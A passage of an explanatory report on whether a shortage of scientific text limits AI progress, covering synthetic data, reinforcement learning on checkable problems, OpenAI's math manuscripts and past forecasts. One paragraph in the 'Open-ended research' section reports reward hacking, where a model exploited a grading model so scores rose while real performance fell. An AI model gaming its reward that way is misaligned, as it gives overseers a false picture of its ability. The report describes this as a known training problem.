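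Test scores may not reveal these errors. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 word problems from each of two generators. Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote a problem and a solution every time, while only 68 percent of those from SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model, had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still did better, probably because it was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Training on flawed text can evidently improve a model's scores on general tests, but a chemist who asks that model for a melting point needs the right number.

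Generating the text is cheap. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the rental prices of $2.50 to $3.00 an hour that Tramel assumes, this would cost about $40,000. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1 million.

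Even explaining every English paper would be within a large developer's compute budget. At 8,000 tokens each, 170 million papers contain 1.4 trillion tokens, and the explained versions would contain about 3.4 trillion. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, so reading the papers and writing the new versions would take around 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half a percent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B, though chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Having the same model reread each paper and its new version to check for errors would roughly double the compute.

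An explained paper of 20,000 tokens has about 16,000 words and takes a person an hour just to read. Reading all 21.5 million of Qin and colleagues' explained papers once would take more than 11,000 people a full working year, and checking the derivations would take far longer. Developers can have experts check samples, which gives them an error rate but leaves most of the errors uncorrected. Checking everything is realistic only where a program can do it, as with computer code and formal proofs.

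## Training on problems whose answers can be checked

A developer can train a model without giving it any text to imitate if a program can check the model's answers. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes its own attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek's report on a model it trained to reason, describes the best documented early case. The report is old for this field, but the leading companies publish much less about their own methods.

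### Sixteen attempts at one problem

In one of DeepSeek's example problems, n positive numbers, a₁ to aₙ, add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only value of n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

One solution treats each square root as the length of a sloping line that goes aₖ across and 2k − 1 up. Laid end to end, the lines reach a point 17 across and n² up, because the first n odd numbers add up to n². The shortest path to that point is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If this equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, and the only factors that work are 1 and 289, which give m = 145 and n = 12.

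The model never sees this solution during reinforcement learning. Training on such a problem has four steps:

1. The model attempts the problem 16 times. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 12 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
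4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and attempts with negative scores become less likely.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach 12. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. (DeepSeek also rewarded attempts for following the required layout, and limited how far each update could move the model.)

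The program checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 12 through a false argument gets the same reward as one with a valid argument. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

This kind of training uses very little human writing. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics problems averaged 122 tokens each, for a total of 3.2 million tokens, about as much text as 320 papers. The model generated the rest of the text it trained on. More prose would not have helped, because a review article about enzymes, for example, doesn't contain problems for the model to attempt or answers to check its attempts against.

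### What DeepSeek got from it

DeepSeek first applied the method directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and called the result R1-Zero. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's attempts also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

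The training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or 5.3 million attempts in all. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens, 1.4 percent of the number it was pretrained on. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The final R1 model needed further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brought the total, excluding pretraining, to $294,000.

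It is hard to say how far developers have scaled this training since. The 2026 experiments with published details are mostly small, and the most useful one for this section used about 1.2 million attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. OpenAI has not named the model that wrote its October 2026 mathematics manuscripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its ability comes from reinforcement learning. Spending gives a rough indication of scale. *A Stargate for Data*, an undated essay by willdepue, estimates that AI companies pay outside data suppliers about $7 billion a year, and attributes much of the past year's visible progress to carefully collected training text and custom tasks for reinforcement learning.

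### Whether training adds ability or only reliability

A base model has finished pretraining but has had no reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained with reinforcement learning can solve problems that their base models cannot. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in 100 therefore has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

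The trained models did better when given one try at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows one run in detail, in which Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

| Training steps | Practice problems, one try | Practice problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
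|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-try accuracy on the practice problems more than quadrupled, but the number of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve 23 and a trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve.

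A model with hundreds of tries will sometimes guess the right answer. This can happen on AIME because its answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school word problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

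A smaller study supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

For most users, the gain in reliability matters more than the lost coverage, because they don't want to search 256 answers for the correct one. Formal proof is an exception, because a program can pick out the one valid proof in 256. If training removes these rare successes, the developer loses proofs it could have used.

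### Replies from longer and more selective training

One reply is that most experiments stop too early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, even on a lenient count that should leave little room for gains from formatting. This is evidence of better reasoning, but it does not establish that the base model could not have solved the same problems.

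Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that ordinary training is mostly spent on problems that cannot add to the model's abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can only make the model favour certain solutions, and may make it lose others.

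Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-try accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. During training, the model did learn to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The total doesn't show this gain because the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

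Some of those new successes may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so a problem can look impossible when it is only difficult. Another of their experiments avoids this weakness because it compares scores on whole tests. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, giving those attempts a negative reward so that the model would try something else. On difficult tests, the updated model then solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did.

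They turned this into a practical method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or from 16 problems to 19. On three larger tests, the change was between 0 and 0.4 percentage points. The method clearly prevents most of the loss, but the evidence that it adds much new ability comes from just three extra problems solved on the AIME.

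During training, a model seems most likely to lose the ability to solve problems that it already solves only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this loss to training that settles on a wrong approach before the model happens to produce a right one. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, eight attempts will all fail 96 percent of the time. Ordering the problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones might help, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

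Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested only a 7-billion-parameter one, so their findings may not hold for the largest models. The results suggest that short, ordinary training mainly makes a model more reliable, and that better methods can add some ability. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much ability those methods add to a frontier model.

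### What pretraining still supplies

Programs have learned Go from nothing but the rules, but a language model could not learn mathematics that way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. A model that chose tokens at random would never earn its first reward. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough that some will pass the checker.

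DeepSeek explains its own results the same way. The pretraining text for its base model included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose. So R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning from other models before reinforcement learning began.

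The mid-training experiments by Runwal and colleagues support this view, because adding worked science solutions before reinforcement learning mattered far more than changing the mix of problems. A developer short of good technical text may therefore gain less from the same set of problems.

Reinforcement learning also helps models much less with facts than with methods. The next table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant that DeepSeek built from the same base model. R1 had extra fine-tuning, so the differences are not due to reinforcement learning alone.

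| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | +40.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | +29.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | +12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | +7.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | +5.2 |

Rewarding correct answers can train a model to recall a fact more reliably or to detect errors in its first answer. It is a very inefficient way to teach a model the melting point of a compound absent from its training text, because the model would get no reward until it guessed the number.

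But the ceiling set by pretraining can move. Yue and colleagues found that a small model DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. A developer can also save a model's own correct attempts for later training, as DeepSeek did with about 600,000 examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then produces checked synthetic text, though only for subjects where a checker exists.

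### Code and formal proof

Programs take almost no effort to check once tests exist, because a computer can run the code, but preparing the tests can take a lot of work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites that do not publish their tests, and had a model write tests for them. It then discarded tests that correct programs failed and kept those that caught incorrect programs.

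Larger software projects are harder to train on because a program may take a long time to build and test. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software repairs and attributed its small gain on them to slow testing. The result reflected limits of time and engineering in early 2025 and did not show that training is ineffective for such tasks.

Formal proof has the most reliable checks. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This removes the weakness in the earlier example, where a false argument that happened to end in 12 earned full marks. The program needs no answer key, so a developer can pose problems that nobody has solved. But it cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

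### Calculation in physics and chemistry

A calculation in physics or chemistry usually ends in a number or a formula, so a program can mark it much like a competition problem. The program has to accept equivalent answers, such as 0.5 metres and 50 centimetres, and someone has to check the answer key.

DeepSeek's cruder science training used 22,000 multiple-choice questions, with 46.5 percent in chemistry, 30.7 percent in biology and 15.5 percent in physics. A model that guesses among four options will be right in about four of 16 attempts, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the correct guesses. Questions that require a number give a much cleaner signal.

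Even a perfect answer key covers only what theory can predict, so it couldn't be used to determine whether the catalyst in the previous section's example survives at 400 kelvin. Simulations can make more answers checkable, but a model trained on them may learn to exploit their errors.

### Experiments as a check

In laboratory biology, checking an answer often requires an experiment. DeepSeek suggested in its report that models might eventually use chemical or biological reagents to test their answers, but the number of attempts made in training makes that difficult. If each check took a day and cost $100, checking R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cost about $530 million and take more than 14 years in a laboratory that could run 1,000 experiments at a time.

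Experiments are also noisy. Cells die for reasons unrelated to the prediction being tested, so a correct prediction can look wrong the first time. Running each experiment three times would triple the cost. Developers will need methods that learn from far fewer attempts, or cheap preliminary checks that reject most ideas before they are tested in the laboratory.

A cheaper option is to give the model the setup of a finished experiment and ask it to predict the result. The shortage of text limits this option too, because the results come from published papers or private records. Failed experiments would be especially useful, but most laboratories never publish them.

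Unlike rewriting or a mathematical checker, new experiments produce facts about the physical world that nobody knew before. Each result can be used as a reward immediately and as training text later. If a shortage of scientific text comes to limit progress in biology, laboratories that run many experiments automatically will be a more important source of data than another crawl of the web. But their output depends on equipment, materials and the speed of processes in living cells, so it cannot grow as fast as the supply of mathematical proofs.

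### Open-ended research

No answer key exists for questions such as which experiment to run next or whether a result is interesting. A developer can have another model grade the answers, but the model being trained tends to learn to exploit weaknesses in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model that scored helpfulness, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek responded by using such preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

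Human experts are better judges but much slower. For tasks it could not mark reliably, DeepSeek had human annotators create examples for the model to imitate.

A program can check only some of the work in a research project. It can check whether the code for an experiment runs, but someone has to read the finished study to decide whether it answers the question, and expert reviewers can disagree about that. A developer who wanted a million such judgements would have to pay experts, whose time is scarce, to do a great deal of reading.

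### The supply of hard problems

Problems run short in a different way from text, because a set of problems loses value as the model improves. A problem is useful when the model solves it on some attempts but not others. In Chen and colleagues' main run, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. Repeating the set also had diminishing returns. After the fifth pass, success on the practice problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 percent, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72 percent.

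Problems that are too hard are no better. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6 percent of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new problems slightly beyond what their current model can do. Few people can write such problems for the strongest models.

willdepue argues that the internet's supply of hard mathematics and programming tasks is nearly exhausted and that experts already write a large share of the new ones. The work has shifted from simple labelling to specialist tasks and environments, which are software settings where a model can act and a program can check the outcome. An environment for accounting, for instance, might contain a company's invoices, a spreadsheet and a set of errors to find. The expert has to supply the grader too, and a bad grader trains a model to do the wrong thing.

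He forecasts that AI companies will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He gives no source for that or for the current $7 billion, and he is openly enthusiastic about companies that sell data, so both numbers need independent confirmation. But if a difficult task cost $10,000 to write and check, even $7 billion would pay for 700,000 of them, 27 times the number of mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek's R1. Money can relieve this shortage in subjects with enough experts and a clear way to mark the answers.

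### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the field closest to having models that add to its literature. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

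The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s problem about operator algebras. Another manuscript contains a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this manuscript did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure and that people edited its text to make it easier to read.

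About 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results. For these, the argument is very likely sound, and people mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. People have to check the rest by reading the proofs. An OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

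Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that researchers identified errors in some of the papers. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but the final number is still uncertain because mathematicians can take months or years to check a major proof.

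Early reactions from mathematicians are as much about readability as correctness. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and other mathematicians have not yet confirmed the best-known claims.

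Novelty needs a separate check, because Lean will accept a new proof of an old theorem. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

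The remaining 719 manuscripts would add very little training text. They equal less than a day and a half of new arXiv papers at the 2022 rate, and at the average arXiv length they would contain about 13 million tokens. Their content matters more than their size, because a correct proof of an open problem adds something no human text contained, whereas a rewritten paper contains only what its source supports. OpenAI could add the results with Lean proofs to its next training set with little risk of teaching the model false mathematics, but mathematicians will need to read the others first.

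## How the data limit should change forecasts of technical progress

Forecasters have had to consider the supply of technical text since at least 2022, when Minerva was trained on most of arXiv. Some published their numbers and reasons, so readers can check how much the supply affected what happened next.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had helped create the MATH test, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for $5,000 per test to predict the best scores on four AI tests as of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best MATH score was then 6.9 percent. They expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the language model Minerva scored 50.3 percent.

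Steinhardt, in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), notes that Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts fell due, so luck made the miss look worse. But he had also paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, and Minerva's 50.3 percent was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. The contest forecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, but they guessed too high on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

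*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported that scores rose very slowly with model size. As Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, recounts, the paper concluded that progress would need better algorithms rather than just scale. Besides scale, Minerva had a large amount of technical text. So the forecasters of 2021 underestimated what more of the right text could do.

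In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent about an hour forecasting the June 2023 score on the MATH benchmark. They estimated that arXiv held about 10 billion words of mathematics, or 20 billion tokens at two tokens per word, and that Google's Minerva was already using most of it. Steinhardt guessed that Google had also found most mathematical web pages. He thought textbooks, synthetic text and better cleaning could add something, but he didn't expect huge gains from them.

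More text was only one item on his list of possible improvements:

| Possible improvement | Steinhardt's guess at the gain on MATH |
|---|---|
| Choosing better among a model's attempts | 8 points easily, up to 25 |
| More training on technical text | About 5 points |
| A base model trained on more text for its size | About 4 points |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 |
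| A larger model | A couple of points |

He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine and 21 fairly plausible. He also extrapolated from past scores, which had risen 2.9 points a month. That rate would have led to 85 percent, but progress on other tests had usually slowed after a big jump, so he assumed 60 percent of that rate and got 71 percent. After looking at other people's forecasts, he settled on a median of 73 percent, with an 80 percent interval from 55 to 90. Hypermind's forecasters, who had also seen the Minerva result, expected 64.1 percent.

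The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. OpenAI reached it by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with the 26 billion that the largest Minerva model had processed. Extra mathematical text was probably not the cause, although GPT-4's pretraining may have included arXiv. Steinhardt credited the stronger base model and the way OpenAI taught it to write solutions in steps, using its own attempts that had reached the right answer.

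His guess about supply was right for arXiv but wrong for the web, where DeepSeek later found 120 billion tokens of mathematical pages, about seven times as many as Minerva used. The error made little difference to his forecast because he had treated text as one of five sources of progress. A forecaster who had assumed that progress would stop when arXiv ran out would have been badly wrong.

*How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) considers what would happen if developers could never get more than 3.2 trillion tokens. They would reach the limit in May 2025 on the old trend, or in December 2023 if they adopted the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. From then on, all growth in compute would have to go into larger models. The 3.2 trillion limit was only an example, and developers have since passed it. Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly five times as many tokens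 in April 2024.

Nardo also argued that the Chinchilla result, which showed that performance depends heavily on the amount of data, should make people expect advanced AI sooner. People learn language from far less text than models do, so data efficiency could improve a lot, and a system that performs well despite an obvious flaw will do better when someone fixes it. Nardo compared such a system to a runner who posts a good time with her shoelaces untied. One reader replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, whereas a research idea can take decades to find. That is a fair objection to predicting when any particular fix will arrive, but it is a less persuasive reason to doubt that a fix would come at all, since many well-funded groups were going to look for one.

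### What people predicted about the data wall

People who warned early that data might limit progress usually thought it unlikely. Villalobos and colleagues note that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate. He explained his optimism only vaguely. In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked why data would not be the constraint, and Amodei answered that the world has many sources of data and that developers can also generate it. He added that having to rely on reinforcement learning instead of predicting text would slow developers down, because they would have to design the rewards.

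By July 2025, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within the next two years at 20 or 25 percent, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. That forecast covers a stall from any cause, so it doesn't show that he had raised his estimate of the risk from data. The forecast period runs until July 2027.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that training ever larger models on more scraped text could soon hit serious bottlenecks, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out". But he thought that developers would probably solve the problem, and that the solution might improve models dramatically.

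Aschenbrenner reasoned that students learn mathematics by stopping to think, talking to friends and retrying exercises they fail, rather than by reading a dense textbook once at high speed. He wanted an equivalent for language models, and pointed to AlphaGo, which first imitated human games of Go and then played millions of games against itself. As Axios points out, Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so he had a financial interest in the optimistic case.

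He made a side prediction that is easier to check. He expected the gaps between developers to widen and open models to have a much harder time competing, because each company would keep its solution secret. DeepSeek estimated that its 2026 open model trailed the best closed ones by 3 to 6 months at reasoning, which counts against this prediction, though DeepSeek was judging its own model.

The most quoted statement came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because computing power was growing and data was not. He compared training data to fossil fuel and said the field had reached "peak data". He expected agents, synthetic data and models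 that reason to come next.

OpenAI employees told reporters in late 2024 that Orion, the company's next large model, was better than earlier models at language but possibly no better at coding. They partly blamed a shortage of good text, and some thought that synthetic data was making Orion resemble older models.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 percent chance that a lack of data stalls scaling | No general stall |
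| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Possible stall, but developers will probably find a way round | Developers found one for problems with checkable answers |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Wider gaps between developers, and weaker open models | Little sign of it in DeepSeek's estimate |
| Sutskever, December 2024 | Pretraining in its old form will end | Partly right: disclosed training sets stopped growing for about a year |
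| Sutskever, December 2024 | Agents, synthetic data and reasoning come next | Right |

A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen scores well, but that one result can't show whether 10 percent was a better estimate than 3 or 25 percent. Aschenbrenner and Sutskever gave no probabilities for these claims, so nobody can score the claims properly. The table does rule out the simplest reading of Sutskever's talk, that AI would stop improving because text had stopped growing, though he didn't predict that himself.

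### Scores since 2024

Progress sped up during the period the warnings covered. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has roughly held.

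Progress was fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but that can't explain a change of this size.

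Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects, is a better test of specialist knowledge. The best models scored below 10 percent when it came out in January 2025, and Google reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro that November. The questions require both recall and reasoning, and many are mathematical, so the total score can't show whether recall or reasoning improved.

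Forecasters got better at short-range predictions too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey in which people predicted scores for the end of 2025:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
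| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the starting score from 2 to 24 percent around the time of the survey. Still, all the percentage scores were within about 20 points of their forecasts, whereas the 2021 contest's forecast for MATH was off by almost 38.

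The improvement may not have lasted. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its writer's January 2026 forecast of how long a software task models would be able to complete by the end of the year already looked too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought she had been wrong about that too, although the case turned out to be more ambiguous than she had assumed.

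### Why text could still matter

These results are strong evidence against a general stall, but for three main reasons they are much weaker evidence that the supply of text no longer matters.

The best results are on tests that suit training without new text. A program can check answers to FrontierMath's problems, so developers can train models on similar problems instead. A near-perfect score on FrontierMath is almost no evidence of how well a model does in subjects where no such check exists. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, gained far more in competition mathematics than on short factual questions.

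Another is that the text limit may not have applied yet. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the public supply will be used up in 2028. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in ever larger pretraining runs to two temporary causes: AI companies ran out of chips while they waited for new data centres, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. If that is right, developers in 2025 were short of chips rather than text, and whether text limits training will become clear only when the new data centres are ready.

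Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with unlimited text. For example, models might have improved at biology twice as fast if the literature had been ten times larger.

The same evidence should change a forecaster's belief in the two claims by very different amounts. As an illustration, suppose that in 2024 a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance to the claim that a shortage of text would stall AI in general within a few years. The results since then had perhaps a 10 percent chance of happening if the claim was true and an 80 percent chance if it was false. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's probability should fall to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 5 percent. Records in mathematics are weaker evidence against the claim that the shortage will slow progress in biology, because they are nearly as likely if that claim is true (say 60 percent) as if it is false (80 percent). A starting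 probability of 30 percent for that claim would therefore fall only to about 24 percent.

### How current forecasts treat data

Most published forecasts give the supply of text little or no explicit role. The main exception is Epoch AI, whose 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 estimated separate limits for electricity, chips, data and the time signals need to pass through a very large model.

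With web text alone, the data limit came to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The median limit for chips was 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 11 times as high, so text would have run short almost two years before chips if compute grew fourfold a year. Adding images, video and audio raised the data limit to between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide because the estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. For the top of the range, Epoch AI assumed about 6,000 trillion tokens of text and images, doubled this for growth by 2030, removed 80 percent as poor quality and let the model train on the rest 10 times. It also counted a second of video as up to 100 tokens. Epoch AI says that research is too scarce to conclude how well tokens from one kind of data, such as cat videos, can replace tokens from another, such as organic chemistry.

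Epoch AI left synthetic data out of this projection but did estimate how much compute it would take. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of its current one, on text that the current one writes. The new model will have about 3.2 times as many parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the current model, or 20 if that model reasons at ten times the usual length to produce better text. Training on the token takes 6 operations per parameter of the new model, which equals about 19 per parameter of the current one. With the longer reasoning, writing the text takes almost as much compute as training on it, so using synthetic text would roughly double the total compute.

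Doubling the compute required would use up only about half a year of growth in compute. The weak point is the assumption that text a model writes with ten times more reasoning is as good as text from a model trained with ten times more compute. Epoch AI calls the idea very speculative.

In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI treats compute as the main driver of progress and lists data among other crucial factors. It also expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, a useful distinction when forecasting biology or engineering.

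The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts mainly from the length of software tasks that models can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) use a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for that length. Their model has inputs for computing power and software improvements, but none for the amount of text left to train on. In effect, it assumes that developers will keep finding substitutes for text as fast as they have so far. That assumption is reasonable for software, where programs can test the results, but it carries over poorly to medicine.

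The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030 and estimates the supply, but does not combine them into a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys people instead of building a model, so its forecasts reflect the limited supply of text only if respondents considered it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects human-level AI by 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong track record) by 2047, both assuming that it arrives this century.

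| Forecast | Treatment of data |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | Estimates a limit, without synthetic data |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Discusses data as one factor, with compute as the main driver |
| AI Futures Project | No separate input for text |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mentions data as a possible bottleneck |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Leaves it to each participant |

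People on internet forums have argued for years about forecasts that leave out the data limit. *The Data Wall is Important*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that people who extend a straight line on a graph ignore that one of the inputs behind the trend is running out. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment in a LessWrong discussion, tentatively predicts that text will fall short by 2030 even if models train on it repeatedly. Estimates of how much a model can learn from limited text come from public research that nearly always assumed unlimited text. A few years of deliberate work inside AI companies could make these estimates obsolete.

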